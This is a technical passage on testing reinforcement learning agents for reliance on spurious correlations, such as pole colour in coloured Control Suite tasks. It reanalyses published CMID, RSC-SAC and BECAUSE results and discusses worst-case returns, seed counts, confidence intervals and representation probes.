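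The calculation also shows that the gap between common and rare combinations is hard to estimate from two averages. From the uncorrelated to the reversed test, SVEA loses 138 points and the CMID version loses 133, which implies nearly equal gaps of 308 and 295. The CMID version's uncorrelated return, 878.8, is the average of its common and rare returns. If the common return is at most 1,000, the rare return must be at least about 758, so the gap is at most about 242, somewhat less than the implied 295. CMID clearly raised the return on rare combinations, but these averages don't show how much of the gap it closed.

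Only direct measurement on each combination can settle that. Dunion and colleagues did this for cartpole, with ten episodes per combination for each of the five runs, and plotted the returns for the four combinations separately. SVEA failed to learn an optimal policy for any combination and did worst on the two combinations that were rare in training, a green A and a blue B. Dunion and colleagues do not tabulate the returns for each combination, and their released data set does not include them. It does contain the returns of every run in the main reversed and uncorrelated comparisons, so readers can recompute those intervals.

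### Failure to learn and failure to generalise

DrQ's implied returns are consistent with an agent that relies on colour. It does well on common combinations and badly on rare ones, which is a failure to generalise. SVEA also does badly on rare combinations, but its return on common combinations is about 350 points below DrQ's, so it also failed to learn the training task properly.

Dunion and colleagues attribute SVEA's trouble in training to the difficulty of learning a separate policy for each body without using colour to tell the bodies apart. This explains a low return on rare combinations better than a low return on common ones, where colour identifies the body correctly. SVEA may have needed more training, or it may have learned a compromise policy for both bodies.

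The hopper task shows another kind of learning failure. SVEA's reversed return there was 686.3, with a standard error of 170.8 over five runs. Four runs at 858 and one at zero would give almost exactly these figures. If so, none of the five agents scored close to the average, and one failed run lowered it rather than a general sensitivity to the shift. The backward calculation also gives an implausible result on this task. It implies a return of about 350 on common combinations and 704 on rare ones, and it is hard to see why an agent would do twice as well on combinations it had hardly practised.

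An agent that has learned very little can look robust, as DBC did on the door-opening task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, language-model agents learned to answer factual questions, and a cue tied to those questions raised unnecessary searches on mathematics problems by up to 39 percentage points. The agents' accuracy on mathematics stayed flat during training, and cues tied to mathematics had no comparable effect. A shortcut may therefore appear only after the agent becomes competent, and a test run before then would miss it. This evidence comes from two kinds of question and has not been replicated in continuous control.

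The designer can compare each agent's common return with a reference, which is the common return of the same agent trained without the correlation. If the two are close but the rare return is much lower, this suggests that the agent failed to generalise. If the common return is also far below the reference, the designer should fix the training before drawing conclusions about the shift.

### Worst-combination return and the ratio to training return

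The worst-combination return is the lowest of the four mean returns,

$$R_{\min}=\min_{u,v}R(u,v).$$

No mixture of the four combinations can push the agent's expected return below this value, so it is useful when nobody knows the correlation after deployment. It can mislead in three ways:

- One body may simply be harder to control. The return on the same combination after uncorrelated training shows whether this is so.
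- The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If all four true means are equal and each estimate has a standard error of 50, the lowest will on average be about 51 points below the truth. The designer can avoid this by using half the episodes to pick the worst combination and the other half to estimate its return.
- Averaging over runs first can hide failures. Suppose half the runs earn 200 on a green A and 800 on a blue B, and the other half do the opposite. Both averages are 500, although every agent has a combination on which it earns 200. The designer should therefore find the minimum within each run and then average the minima.

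An agent can also have a good mean return on a combination and still fail badly in occasional episodes. For safety-critical tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting tail measures, such as the average over the worst share of outcomes. For a control test, this could be the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes on each combination.

Another common score is the ratio of test return to training return. It makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare, but a lower training return raises it. From the implied returns above, SVEA would average about 510 at the training correlation and DrQ about 842. Their returns in the reversed test are 233 and 201, which give ratios of 0.46 and 0.24. SVEA looks almost twice as robust by this score, but most of the difference comes from its weaker training. The generalisation gap that Kirk and colleagues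 define, training return minus test return, has the same weakness. It is 277 for SVEA and 641 for DrQ. Either score can mislead unless read alongside the returns, and both change with $p$ even when the agent stays the same.

### Tuning without access to the test correlation

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the weight on the CMID loss. An earlier section advised against choosing them by the return after the shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), a study of medical classifiers, cites a finding from a data set of coloured digits that most of the gains from methods designed for distribution shift vanished once researchers stopped using the test environment to choose settings. Dunion and colleagues do not say which environment's returns they used in their grid search.

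The clinical study considers two alternatives. One is to select settings on held-out data from the training environments, and the other is to select them on a validation environment whose spurious correlation lies between those of training and test. Both have a drawback in a control test with four combinations. At $p=0.95$, an improvement of 100 points on rare combinations raises the training return by only five, so it has little effect on selection by training return. An environment with intermediate correlation contains the same four combinations as the test, and its average return combines the same two means with different weights, so selecting on it uses much of the information the test is supposed to withhold.

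Tuning on a different shift avoids this. For example, the designer could tune on a correlation between body shape and floor colour, then test on one between body shape and body colour. The result would be better evidence of whether the settings carry over to a correlation the designer did not foresee.

The agents also need equal tuning effort. *CRAX* (2026) tested safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which try to earn reward while respecting constraints. It reports that changing one shared setting, which limits the size of policy updates, raised three algorithms' scores from 25–34 to about 81 on one task, putting them ahead of a rival that had beaten them. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise testing at least the same number of settings for every algorithm.

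They also recommend tuning in two stages, with a fresh set of random seeds for the final evaluation. A seed is the number that starts the random generator, but researchers also use the word loosely for one independent training run. Without fresh seeds, the reported score is inflated because the search selects settings partly by luck. If ten settings are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 50, the setting with the highest estimate will on average appear 77 points better than it is.

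### How many training runs

Patterson and colleagues say that five runs, the number Dunion and colleagues used, are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed. In one of their examples, about 5% of runs fail badly, so ten runs will miss the failure about 60% of the time. *CRAX* measured how the 95% confidence interval narrows as runs are added. The interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 runs because the agent occasionally failed to learn.

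The number needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each agent needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations between runs of the two agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the equal-variance version to language-model training. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

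On the reversed cartpole test, CMID's lead of 513 points over SVEA is large enough to detect with five runs. Its lead over TED is only 169 points, and both agents vary much more between runs. The formula gives about 40 runs per agent to detect a difference of that size, but this figure is rough because the standard deviations are estimated from five runs.

Extra episodes are a poor substitute for extra runs. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 150 points between runs and 100 between episodes within a run. With five runs of ten episodes, the standard error is about 69. Increasing the episodes to 100 per run lowers it only to 67, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 48.

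### Interval estimates

Dunion and colleagues report standard errors, which Patterson and colleagues advise against because they amount to low-confidence intervals. With five runs and roughly normal returns, an interval of one standard error either side of the mean has about a 63% chance of containing the true value. A 95% interval from Student's $t$-distribution extends 2.78 standard errors either side. On the reversed cartpole test, the 95% intervals are 163 to 303 for SVEA, 530 to 962 for CMID and 155 to 999 for TED. These intervals still support CMID's advantage over SVEA, but they don't distinguish CMID from TED.

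Bootstrap intervals don't require normality. The designer resamples the runs with replacement thousands of times, computes the mean each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the means. Patterson and colleagues recommend this as the default, but it needs enough runs. With five, the interval is typically less than two-thirds as wide as the $t$ interval. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, checked bootstrap intervals against about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each of fourteen classic tasks. They used a strict standard, requiring the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. With the tasks weighted equally, the intervals needed somewhere between 50 and 100 or more runs per task to become reliable.

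Agarwal and colleagues propose resampling runs within each task and combining the tasks, which works with fewer runs. They used this method to re-examine published results on six Control Suite tasks and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. A correlation-shift test can combine its four tasks in the same way, but the designer should keep common and rare combinations separate. The resampling should also draw whole runs, because 40 episodes from one trained agent are not 40 independent trials of the algorithm.

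Each run supplies both common and rare returns, so the designer can compute the gap between them within each run and then an interval over the gaps. This removes differences in overall skill between runs. Pairing different algorithms by seed can also help. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* pairs them using 50 shared seeds, although two algorithms that start from the same seed may soon behave so differently that pairing helps little.

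Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores. Patterson and colleagues warn that it can discard failures a researcher needs to know about. If SVEA's hopper runs were four at 858 and one at zero, dropping the lowest and highest would give 858 and hide the failed run. Plotting every run's return on each combination avoids this problem. Counting the runs that pass some threshold is less useful as a main result, because detecting a difference can take many seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in grid worlds, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learned the task would take 93 seeds.

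*Memory or a Clock?* also found that more seeds cannot make up for too few test environments. With a fixed panel of 64 maps, 21 seeds would be enough to estimate the difference between two agents to within 5 percentage points, but a claim about new maps would need 178. The coloured Control Suite tasks have only two bodies and two colours each, so a hundred runs would give a precise answer only about that pairing. To support a claim about colour correlations in general, the designer would have to repeat the test with other colours and bodies.

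## What the tests have found in simulated control tasks

In 2023, Dunion and colleagues trained five agents on four coloured Control Suite tasks at a correlation strength of 0.95. They then tested the agents with the correlation reversed and with it removed. The agents date from 2020 to 2023. The tables give mean zero-shot returns over five training runs with ten episodes each, plus or minus one standard error.

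Reversed correlation:

| Agent | Cartpole swing-up | Walker walk | Finger spin | Hopper stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 746.0 ± 77.8 | 793.5 ± 36.0 | 939.5 ± 19.1 | 826.0 ± 15.6 |
| SVEA | 233.1 ± 25.3 | 460.8 ± 50.7 | 633.8 ± 122.6 | 686.3 ± 170.8 |
| SVEA with TED | 577.0 ± 152.0 | 542.7 ± 115.1 | 755.4 ± 75.8 | 623.5 ± 166.7 |
| CURL | 262.4 ± 34.8 | 285.7 ± 54.3 | 386.3 ± 141.5 | 305.6 ± 160.4 |
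| DrQ | 201.2 ± 20.7 | 417.3 ± 32.1 | 843.3 ± 49.1 | 531.8 ± 182.6 |

No correlation:

| Agent | Cartpole swing-up | Walker walk | Finger spin | Hopper stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 878.8 ± 12.4 | 815.3 ± 29.9 | 953.2 ± 16.4 | 816.1 ± 37.2 |
| SVEA | 371.5 ± 21.0 | 652.4 ± 34.3 | 680.1 ± 98.4 | 526.8 ± 182.2 |
| SVEA with TED | 667.4 ± 120.6 | 560.7 ± 68.6 | 820.7 ± 59.6 | 643.3 ± 171.0 |
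| CURL | 523.8 ± 83.6 | 606.3 ± 50.8 | 561.7 ± 119.9 | 342.9 ± 151.1 |
| DrQ | 521.6 ± 55.3 | 652.5 ± 26.4 | 872.0 ± 30.3 | 531.6 ± 149.5 |

CMID has the highest average in every column. If the five agents were equally good, a given agent would lead in all four tasks by chance about once in 625 times. CMID's overall lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although several of the individual differences could be. When training continued after the switch, some of the other agents eventually caught up with CMID and others never recovered.

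### Where the 77% comes from

Dunion and colleagues summarise these results as an average increase of 77% over SVEA, which matches the mean of the eight percentages in the table, one for each combination of task and test. The table also lists the differences in points. The 95% intervals are for the difference between two averages, allowing for unequal variances and assuming roughly normal returns.

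| Task | Test | Gain over SVEA | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Reversed | 220% | 513 | 300 to 725 |
| Cartpole | Uncorrelated | 137% | 507 | 449 to 566 |
| Walker | Reversed | 72% | 333 | 187 to 479 |
| Walker | Uncorrelated | 25% | 163 | 58 to 268 |
| Finger | Reversed | 48% | 306 | −33 to 644 |
| Finger | Uncorrelated | 40% | 273 | 2 to 545 |
| Hopper | Reversed | 20% | 140 | −334 to 613 |
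| Hopper | Uncorrelated | 55% | 289 | −212 to 791 |

A percentage gain is largest where the base agent did worst, so the two cartpole results pull the mean up. Without them the mean is 43.5%, and the median of all eight results is 52%. If returns are added across tasks before dividing, CMID's total is 64% higher than SVEA's in the reversed test and 55% higher in the uncorrelated one. All these summaries show a large gain, but the mean of 77% is a poor guide to what CMID would add on a new task.

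The gain is clear on cartpole and walker and borderline on finger spin. Five runs are too few to tell whether there is a gain on hopper. CMID's lead is also less certain against the best of the other agents than against SVEA. In the reversed finger test, for example, CMID beat SVEA by 306 points but beat DrQ, which scored 843.3, by only 96, with a standard error of about 53.

### What each task contributes

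Solving for the returns on common and rare combinations, as in the previous section, helps to show whether an agent relied on colour or never learned the task well. On cartpole, sampling error left it unclear how much of the gap CMID closed, but walker gives a clearer answer:

| Agent on walker | Implied common return | Implied rare return |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 840 ± 75 | 791 ± 40 |
| SVEA | 865 ± 92 | 440 ± 56 |
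| SVEA with TED | 581 ± 193 | 541 ± 128 |
| CURL | 963 ± 123 | 250 ± 61 |
| DrQ | 914 ± 66 | 391 ± 36 |

SVEA, CURL and DrQ appear to walk well with the usual colours and badly with the unusual ones. CMID does about as well as SVEA on the common combinations of body and colour and outperforms it only on the rare ones, as one would expect if it had stopped using colour to identify the body. TED also scores similarly on common and rare combinations, but its scores are much lower, so it may not have learned to walk well with either body.

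Finger spin is a weaker test because reversing the correlation made little difference to DrQ, which earned 843 with the correlation reversed and 872 without it, a difference well within the error. One policy may spin both versions of the object nearly as well as two specialised policies would, or the difference in shape may be easy to see. Training a specialist on each version would show which. SVEA's low return on this task is probably due to a training problem, since DrQ did much better under the same correlation. CMID's 48% gain over SVEA therefore comes partly from fixing that problem, and its gain over DrQ in the same test is only 11%.

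On hopper, every agent except CMID has a standard error of about 150 points or more, so failed training runs probably affected other agents as well as SVEA. CMID's runs were much more consistent, which is useful evidence that it trains more reliably, but this difference in reliability makes the effect of the correlation shift hard to see. Most of the evidence that agents relied on colour and that CMID reduced this reliance therefore comes from cartpole and walker.

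### The test on 216 unseen colours

Dunion and colleagues also tested the cartpole agents at the end of training on poles in 216 other colours, made by combining six evenly spaced levels each of red, green and blue.

| Agent | Mean return over all 216 colours | Return on its worst colour | Return on its best colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 220 ± 27 | 166 ± 14 | 589 ± 87 |
| SVEA with CMID | 692 ± 166 | 379 ± 70 | 834 ± 106 |

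This test measures a diversity shift, because the agent has never learned to pair these colours with either length. It shows how the encoder responds to inputs outside its training data. The gap between the worst and best colours probably overstates the true range, because they are the extremes of 216 noisy averages.

Colour carries no information about the pole in either the uncorrelated test or the test with unseen colours. SVEA averaged 371.5 in the uncorrelated test, about 150 points more than with unseen colours. The extra loss presumably comes from the colours being unfamiliar, for instance because the encoder produces vectors that the policy never received in training. CMID averaged 187 points less with unseen colours than in the uncorrelated test, but the standard error is about 167, so the difference may be due to chance.

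CMID leads SVEA by 472 points on unseen colours and by 507 in the uncorrelated test. The lead on unseen colours adds little evidence that CMID is especially good at handling novelty, because an agent that is much better at swinging up either pole would show a similar lead in both tests.

### Driving and robot-arm tasks

Ding and colleagues, also in 2023, tested eight agents on their driving and robot-arm tasks, which use state vectors. They divided every score by SAC's return in the training environment, so SAC's training score is always 1.00. Each cell of the table shows the training score first and the score after the shift second. "Normal noise" and "uniform noise" are the two agents trained with random disturbances of the state.

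| Task | SAC | Normal noise | Uniform noise | ATLA | DBC | Active | MoCoDA | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distraction* | | | | | | | | |
| Lift | 1.00 → 0.58 | 0.92 → 0.31 | 0.97 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.12 | 0.99 → 0.35 | 0.79 → 0.46 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Wipe | 1.00 → 0.16 | 0.99 → 0.06 | 0.97 → 0.06 | 0.96 → 0.29 | 0.31 → 0.19 | 0.93 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.01 | 0.92 → 0.85 |
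| Brightness | 1.00 → 0.56 | 1.04 → 0.55 | 1.02 → 0.54 | 0.99 → 0.48 | 0.75 → 0.52 | 1.02 → 0.47 | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| CarType | 1.00 → 0.63 | 0.79 → 0.53 | 0.88 → 0.39 | 0.88 → 0.52 | 0.86 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.96 → 1.03 |
| *Composition* | | | | | | | | |
| Stack | 1.00 → 0.26 | 0.86 → 0.33 | 0.92 → 0.23 | 0.88 → 0.21 | 0.12 → 0.03 | 0.90 → 0.24 | 0.72 → 0.29 | 1.04 → 0.77 |
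| Door | 1.00 → 0.08 | 0.99 → 0.07 | 0.88 → 0.10 | 0.97 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.05 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.98 → 0.61 |
| Crossing | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.89 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 0.96 → 1.04 |
| Behavior | 1.00 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.16 | 1.04 → 0.13 | 0.98 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 0.16 | 1.08 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 0.16 | 1.06 → 1.02 |
| **Average** | 1.00 → 0.40 | 0.92 → 0.31 | 0.95 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.27 | 0.99 → 0.38 | 0.65 → 0.25 | 0.98 → 0.91 |

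SAC lost between 19% and 92% of its return. None of the six other established methods did better than SAC on average after the shift, and they scored below it in 31 of 48 comparisons. Many of those differences are smaller than the reported spread, but some are not. On Crossing, for example, the agent trained with normal noise scored 0.47 ± 0.13 and SAC scored 0.81 ± 0.13.

Ding and colleagues suggest that training on disturbed samples can harm a policy when the test lies outside the range of those disturbances. The results on Lift fit this explanation, since the agent trained with normal noise learned the task almost as well as SAC but lost two-thirds of its return after the shift. Weak training better explains other low scores. MoCoDA reached only 0.57 on Crossing before the shift, and DBC hardly learned three of the four robot-arm tasks and did poorly on the fourth. The results still support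 the narrower claim that protection against small random errors gives no general protection against a broken correlation.

RSC-SAC, the method Ding and colleagues propose, kept most of its training return after the shift in every task, although it learned more slowly than SAC. Its two lowest scores were on Door and Stack, composition tasks in which the arm has to make a movement it never made in the training environment. RSC-SAC trains on such combinations only in transitions that its own model predicts, and those predictions are probably less accurate for a long movement across the table than for a cube of a different colour.

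Examples of generated data from Lift support this account of how the method works. When Ding and colleagues swapped components without the learned causal graph, the generated trajectories mixed the two colours but no longer matched the places where cubes had moved in the original data. With the graph, they mixed the colours and kept the original spatial pattern.

The size of SAC's losses is hard to interpret because the shifted tasks may differ in difficulty from the originals. RSC-SAC scored higher after the shift than before it in four tasks, which could mean that those shifted versions are slightly easier, but a high handle on a nearby door may be hard for any agent to turn. An agent trained directly in each shifted environment would have provided a reference. RSC-SAC's scores are a partial reference, since they show that a return of at least 0.61 is achievable on Door, where SAC earned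 0.08.

The Behavior task deserves less weight than the others. RSC-SAC made its largest gain there, but both the other driver's behaviour and the pairing are new. The seven other agents all scored between 0.13 and 0.16, so they may all have failed in the same way, perhaps by getting stuck behind the other car.

### Why sparsity helped with only one kind of correlation

The sparsity penalty helped SAC under distraction but not under composition. It adds $\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1$ to the loss, where $W$ contains the weights from the inputs to the first layer. A weight then stays nonzero only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

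In Lift, the arm needs the cube's exact position to grasp it. The cube's colour shows only which side of the table it is on, which the position already shows. The policy's colour weights can therefore be zero without reducing its return in training. If they are, repainting the cube doesn't change the policy's actions.

In Stack, the policy needs the exact positions of both the cube and the plate, so it has no unnecessary input to remove. A penalty on weights also cannot make up for the lack of training in carrying a cube across the table.

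The penalty could even do harm when two relevant features predict each other perfectly, because it applies equally to irrelevant inputs and to inputs that are redundant only during training. In Crossing, a policy penalized for using more inputs might keep the traffic light and ignore the pedestrian, which would work throughout training but fail when someone crossed on red.

### A test on recorded data

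Lin and colleagues extended the cube-lifting test to offline reinforcement learning in 2024. Their algorithm, BECAUSE, learns a model of the environment of the form

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}M\,\mu(s'),$$

where $T$ is the probability of the next state, and $\phi$ and $\mu$ are learned vectors that describe the current state and action and the next state. Each entry of the matrix $M$ links one component of $\phi$ to one component of $\mu$. Statistical tests decide which links to keep, so the model can in principle drop a link from the cube's colour to its movement. During planning, the algorithm subtracts an estimate of its own uncertainty from the predicted reward, which makes it avoid states that the recordings rarely cover.

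Lin and colleagues compared BECAUSE with ten other methods in three environments, each with three sets of recordings. They report that BECAUSE had the highest success rate in eight of the nine cases without a shift and in eight of the nine with one. They also tested versions of the algorithm with parts removed or changed, and the average success rates are below. "Kept" is the success rate with the shift divided by the rate without it.

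| Version | Without shift | With shift | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BECAUSE | 73.3% | 43.0% | 59% |
| Without pessimistic planning | 64.4% | 32.4% | 50% |
| Without the search for causal links | 57.9% | 33.2% | 57% |
| Links estimated once from all the data | 39.3% | 25.2% | 64% |

The search for causal links raised the success rate both with and without a shift. However, the agent kept almost the same share of its performance under the shift with the search (59%) as without it (57%). On these averages, the causal model improves the agent's performance in general, and any specific protection against a shift is too small to see.

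The averages also only partly measure the effect of correlation shift, because only three of the nine shifted tasks come from Lift. The other six change the number of doors or pedestrians, which doesn't necessarily make a task harder. In the image version of the door-opening task, BECAUSE trained on expert recordings succeeded in 63.7% of episodes without the shift and 73.6% with it. An overall average therefore doesn't show whether the loss on Lift was large or small.

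### A shortcut to the action itself

The December 2025 survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports a more recent test on the cartpole wrapper described earlier. Both agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. StandardPPO received all twelve inputs, including the eight that turn to noise at test time, while CausalPPO received only the four state numbers.

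| Cartpole version | StandardPPO, training | StandardPPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

StandardPPO lost 95% to 97% of its return, and its test scores are about the same as those from random pushing. The fall is larger than in the coloured tasks, as one would expect when the shortcut reveals the action itself.

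CausalPPO's scores are stable by design because its inputs do not change between training and test. The survey reports a gap reduction of 99.8% to 100%, but the algorithm did not have to identify which inputs were spurious. CausalPPO is better seen as a control run that shows what PPO can learn without the shortcut. The gap reduction also does not show that CausalPPO learned less than StandardPPO on the heavy pole, scoring 346 in training compared with 490.

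### Rewarding predictable behaviour

Some methods aim at robustness in general by favouring simple behaviour. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to SAC for trajectories that are easy to predict from their own past. Total correlation extends mutual information to more than two variables:

$$C(x_1;\dots;x_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\prod_i p(x_i)}\right].$$

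Total correlation is measured here across the agent's representations and actions at every step of an episode. A regular walking gait has a high total correlation because each stride resembles the last. In simulated control tasks, You and colleagues report greater robustness to noise and to changes in dynamics than earlier methods achieved. Their experiments also include a test of spurious correlation.

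How much this objective should help depends on the kind of spurious feature. Suppose the state contains extra numbers that are pure noise. In a small sample, some will correlate with the reward by chance. Their past values don't predict their next ones, so the objective favors an encoder that discards them.

Unlike noise, a pole's colour stays the same for the whole episode, so the agent can predict every later value once it has seen the first. If the representation records one of two equally common colours exactly at each of $T$ steps, colour alone contributes $T-1$ bits of total correlation. You et al. train on a lower bound of total correlation, which hardly penalises a constant feature either. Their objective therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to ignore colour in the coloured Control Suite tasks, and success with noisy inputs would not be evidence that it could.

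### Findings that recur

Three separate groups have found that agents trained with ordinary methods can lose much of their return when a correlation changes, even though they did well in training. The finding holds for images and state vectors, for SAC and PPO, and for correlations of 0.95 and 1. The exact drops in return are not comparable, because the studies use different reward scales and some tests change more than the correlation.

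Two of the groups also found that agents trained to withstand other disturbances were not robust to correlation shift. Ding and colleagues showed this for agents trained with noise or against an adversary. Dunion and colleagues found that DrQ and SVEA, which both trained on altered images, still did badly on rare combinations in cartpole and walker. In both cases the training changed something other than the spurious feature, which plausibly explains both failures.

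The evidence for particular remedies is narrower. Dunion and colleagues tested CMID on tasks they had designed, Ding and colleagues did the same with RSC-SAC, and the survey introduced both CausalPPO and its test. The two robot-arm studies, by Lin and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

DBC and MoCoDA, which other researchers had developed to help agents ignore irrelevant features or handle new combinations, scored lower on average than plain SAC when Ding and colleagues tested them. The comparison may have put both methods at a disadvantage, since MoCoDA had only an approximate causal graph and DBC often failed to learn the task. CMID and RSC-SAC could have similar difficulties on tasks their designers did not choose. CMID could be tested on camera images of the cube-lifting task, where colour indicates position instead of shape,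 and RSC-SAC on a state-vector version of coloured cartpole with a noisy measurement of length.

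## Checking what the learned representation encodes

If an agent does well with long blue poles and badly with long green ones, colour affects its behaviour, but the returns don't show which part of the agent is at fault. The encoder may have failed to record the pole's length, or it may have mixed length with colour. Or the encoder may have recorded both correctly, and the policy relies on colour instead of length. CMID changes how the encoder learns, so it may do little if the fault is in the policy.

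### Three agents with identical returns

A made-up example shows why returns alone cannot tell us what the learned representation encodes. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a long pole and −1 for a short one, and let $c$ be 1 for blue and −1 for green.

| Encoder | Output | Policy treats the pole as long when | What would repair the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | $c$ | $c>0$ | A new encoder |
| Mixed | $\ell+3c$ | $\ell+3c>0$ | A new policy, which must be nonlinear |
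| Separate | $\ell$ and $c$ | $\ell+3c>0$ | A new policy, which can be linear |

Since $\ell+3c$ always has the same sign as $c$, all three agents treat every blue pole as long and every green pole as short. They therefore choose the same actions and earn the same return on every combination of length and color. The length can still be recovered from the mixed encoder's output, which is 4 for long blue, 2 for short blue, −2 for long green and −4 for short green. To use it, a policy has to learn that 4 and −2 mean "long" while 2 and −4 mean "short", which it can't do with a single threshold.

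The critic's estimates can also depend on colour. The critic is not used to choose actions at test time, but the actor learns from those estimates, so a repaired actor may return to the colour rule once training resumes.

### Changing one feature in the simulator

The simulator lets the designer change colour and nothing else. With the agent frozen, the designer puts the pole in a fixed pose, renders it in blue and in green, and compares the results. For an agent that receives three frames at once, all three need the new colour. With $f$ for the encoder and $\pi$ for the policy's mean action, the two distances to measure are

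$$D_{\text{colour}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(o_{\text{blue}})-f(o_{\text{green}})\rVert,\qquad A_{\text{colour}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(f(o_{\text{blue}}))-\pi(f(o_{\text{green}}))\rVert,$$

averaged over poses from the agent's own episodes. The same measurement with length, at fixed colour and joint angles, gives $D_{\text{length}}$ and $A_{\text{length}}$. Distances between representations have no natural unit, so $D_{\text{colour}}$ means little until the designer compares it with $D_{\text{length}}$ or with the usual distance between two frames of one episode.

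If $D_{\text{length}}$ is close to zero, the representation does not encode the length. If changing the colour changes the representation but not the action, the policy does not use the encoded colour in those poses. If it changes both, the policy uses colour, as all three agents in the example do.

To tell those agents apart, the designer can look at the direction of the movement. Let $\delta$ be the average change in the representation when a green pole turns blue, and $\bar z$ the average representation. The designer can remove the colour signal by replacing each representation $z$ with

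$$z'=z-\frac{(z-\bar z)\cdot\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta$$

and running the old policy on $z'$. With the separate encoder, this sets $c$ to zero and leaves $\ell$, so the policy now goes by length and handles all four combinations. With the other two encoders, every pole produces the same output and the policy can no longer tell them apart. A rise in return on rare combinations, with no loss on common ones, is therefore good evidence that the policy was at fault. A fall on all combinations is harder to read. The encoder may have stored length along the same direction as colour, or the policy may simply be unable to cope with vectors it never received in training.

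Action distances can miss an effect of colour when the policy is already pushing as hard as it can, because the action cannot increase any further. Comparing the policy's outputs before they are confined to the allowed range can reveal this effect. A small difference in one action can also grow over the 125 decisions of a cartpole episode, while a large one may do no harm, so the designer should read these distances alongside the returns for each combination. Comparing the critic's estimates for the same action and pose in the two colours tests the critic in the same way.

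### Comparing the agent with one that cannot use the feature

Some changes to a feature make the task harder for any agent, so a poor result after the change doesn't prove that the agent relied on a broken correlation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, address this by comparing the agent with policies that lack certain features. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find critical states, meaning states that the agent values more highly than any state it could reach in one step. Many of them come just before a large reward.
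2. Train one network to act on different subsets of the features. Each episode hides a random subset, and the network receives a list of which features are present.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to a new value. Keep the result only if the agent has rarely been in such a state. At the threshold that Gajcin and Dusparic use, this means at most once in the recorded episodes.
4. Run the agent and the reduced policies from there for a few steps. If the agent fails and a reduced policy does much better, flag the state. If every policy fails, the altered task may be impossible.

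Gajcin and Dusparic tested the algorithm in two small grid worlds. In one, a taxi takes passengers to their destinations, and a description of the passenger usually predicts the destination. They trained an agent to rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. The algorithm found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each destination, in which the agent was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged none of the states in which the agent was about to pick someone up, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In the other grid world, an agent had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The algorithm flagged the state in which that car drove through a red light. After they retrained both agents to use the right features in the flagged states, the algorithm flagged no states.

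These results show that, in a task with five or six features and a few actions, the procedure can find a fault the experimenters planted. They considered only four subsets of features in the taxi task and three in the traffic task, and they picked the problem areas by hand. The number of possible subsets doubles with each added feature. Balancing and walking also have few distinct events like dropping off a passenger, so a continuous control version would need another way to choose states.

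The same comparison is easy to make in coloured cartpole, where the reduced policy could come from the control run in which every pole has the same colour. If this policy handles a long pole well from a pose in which the original agent fails with a long green one, the pose itself is manageable.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a feature from the frozen representation. The designer renders images in which all four combinations are equally common, encodes them, trains a classifier as the probe to predict length, and tests it on new poses. A high score means that a model of that size can extract the length from the representation.

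The probe must be trained on uncorrelated data, because at a correlation strength of 0.95, a probe with access only to colour predicts length correctly 95% of the time. The table gives the best possible accuracy for the three encoders in the example. The linear probe applies one threshold to a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, and the flexible probe can learn any rule.

| Encoder | Linear, correlated data | Linear, uncorrelated data | Flexible, uncorrelated data | Linear, trained on blue and tested on green |
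|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed | 97.5% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Separate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

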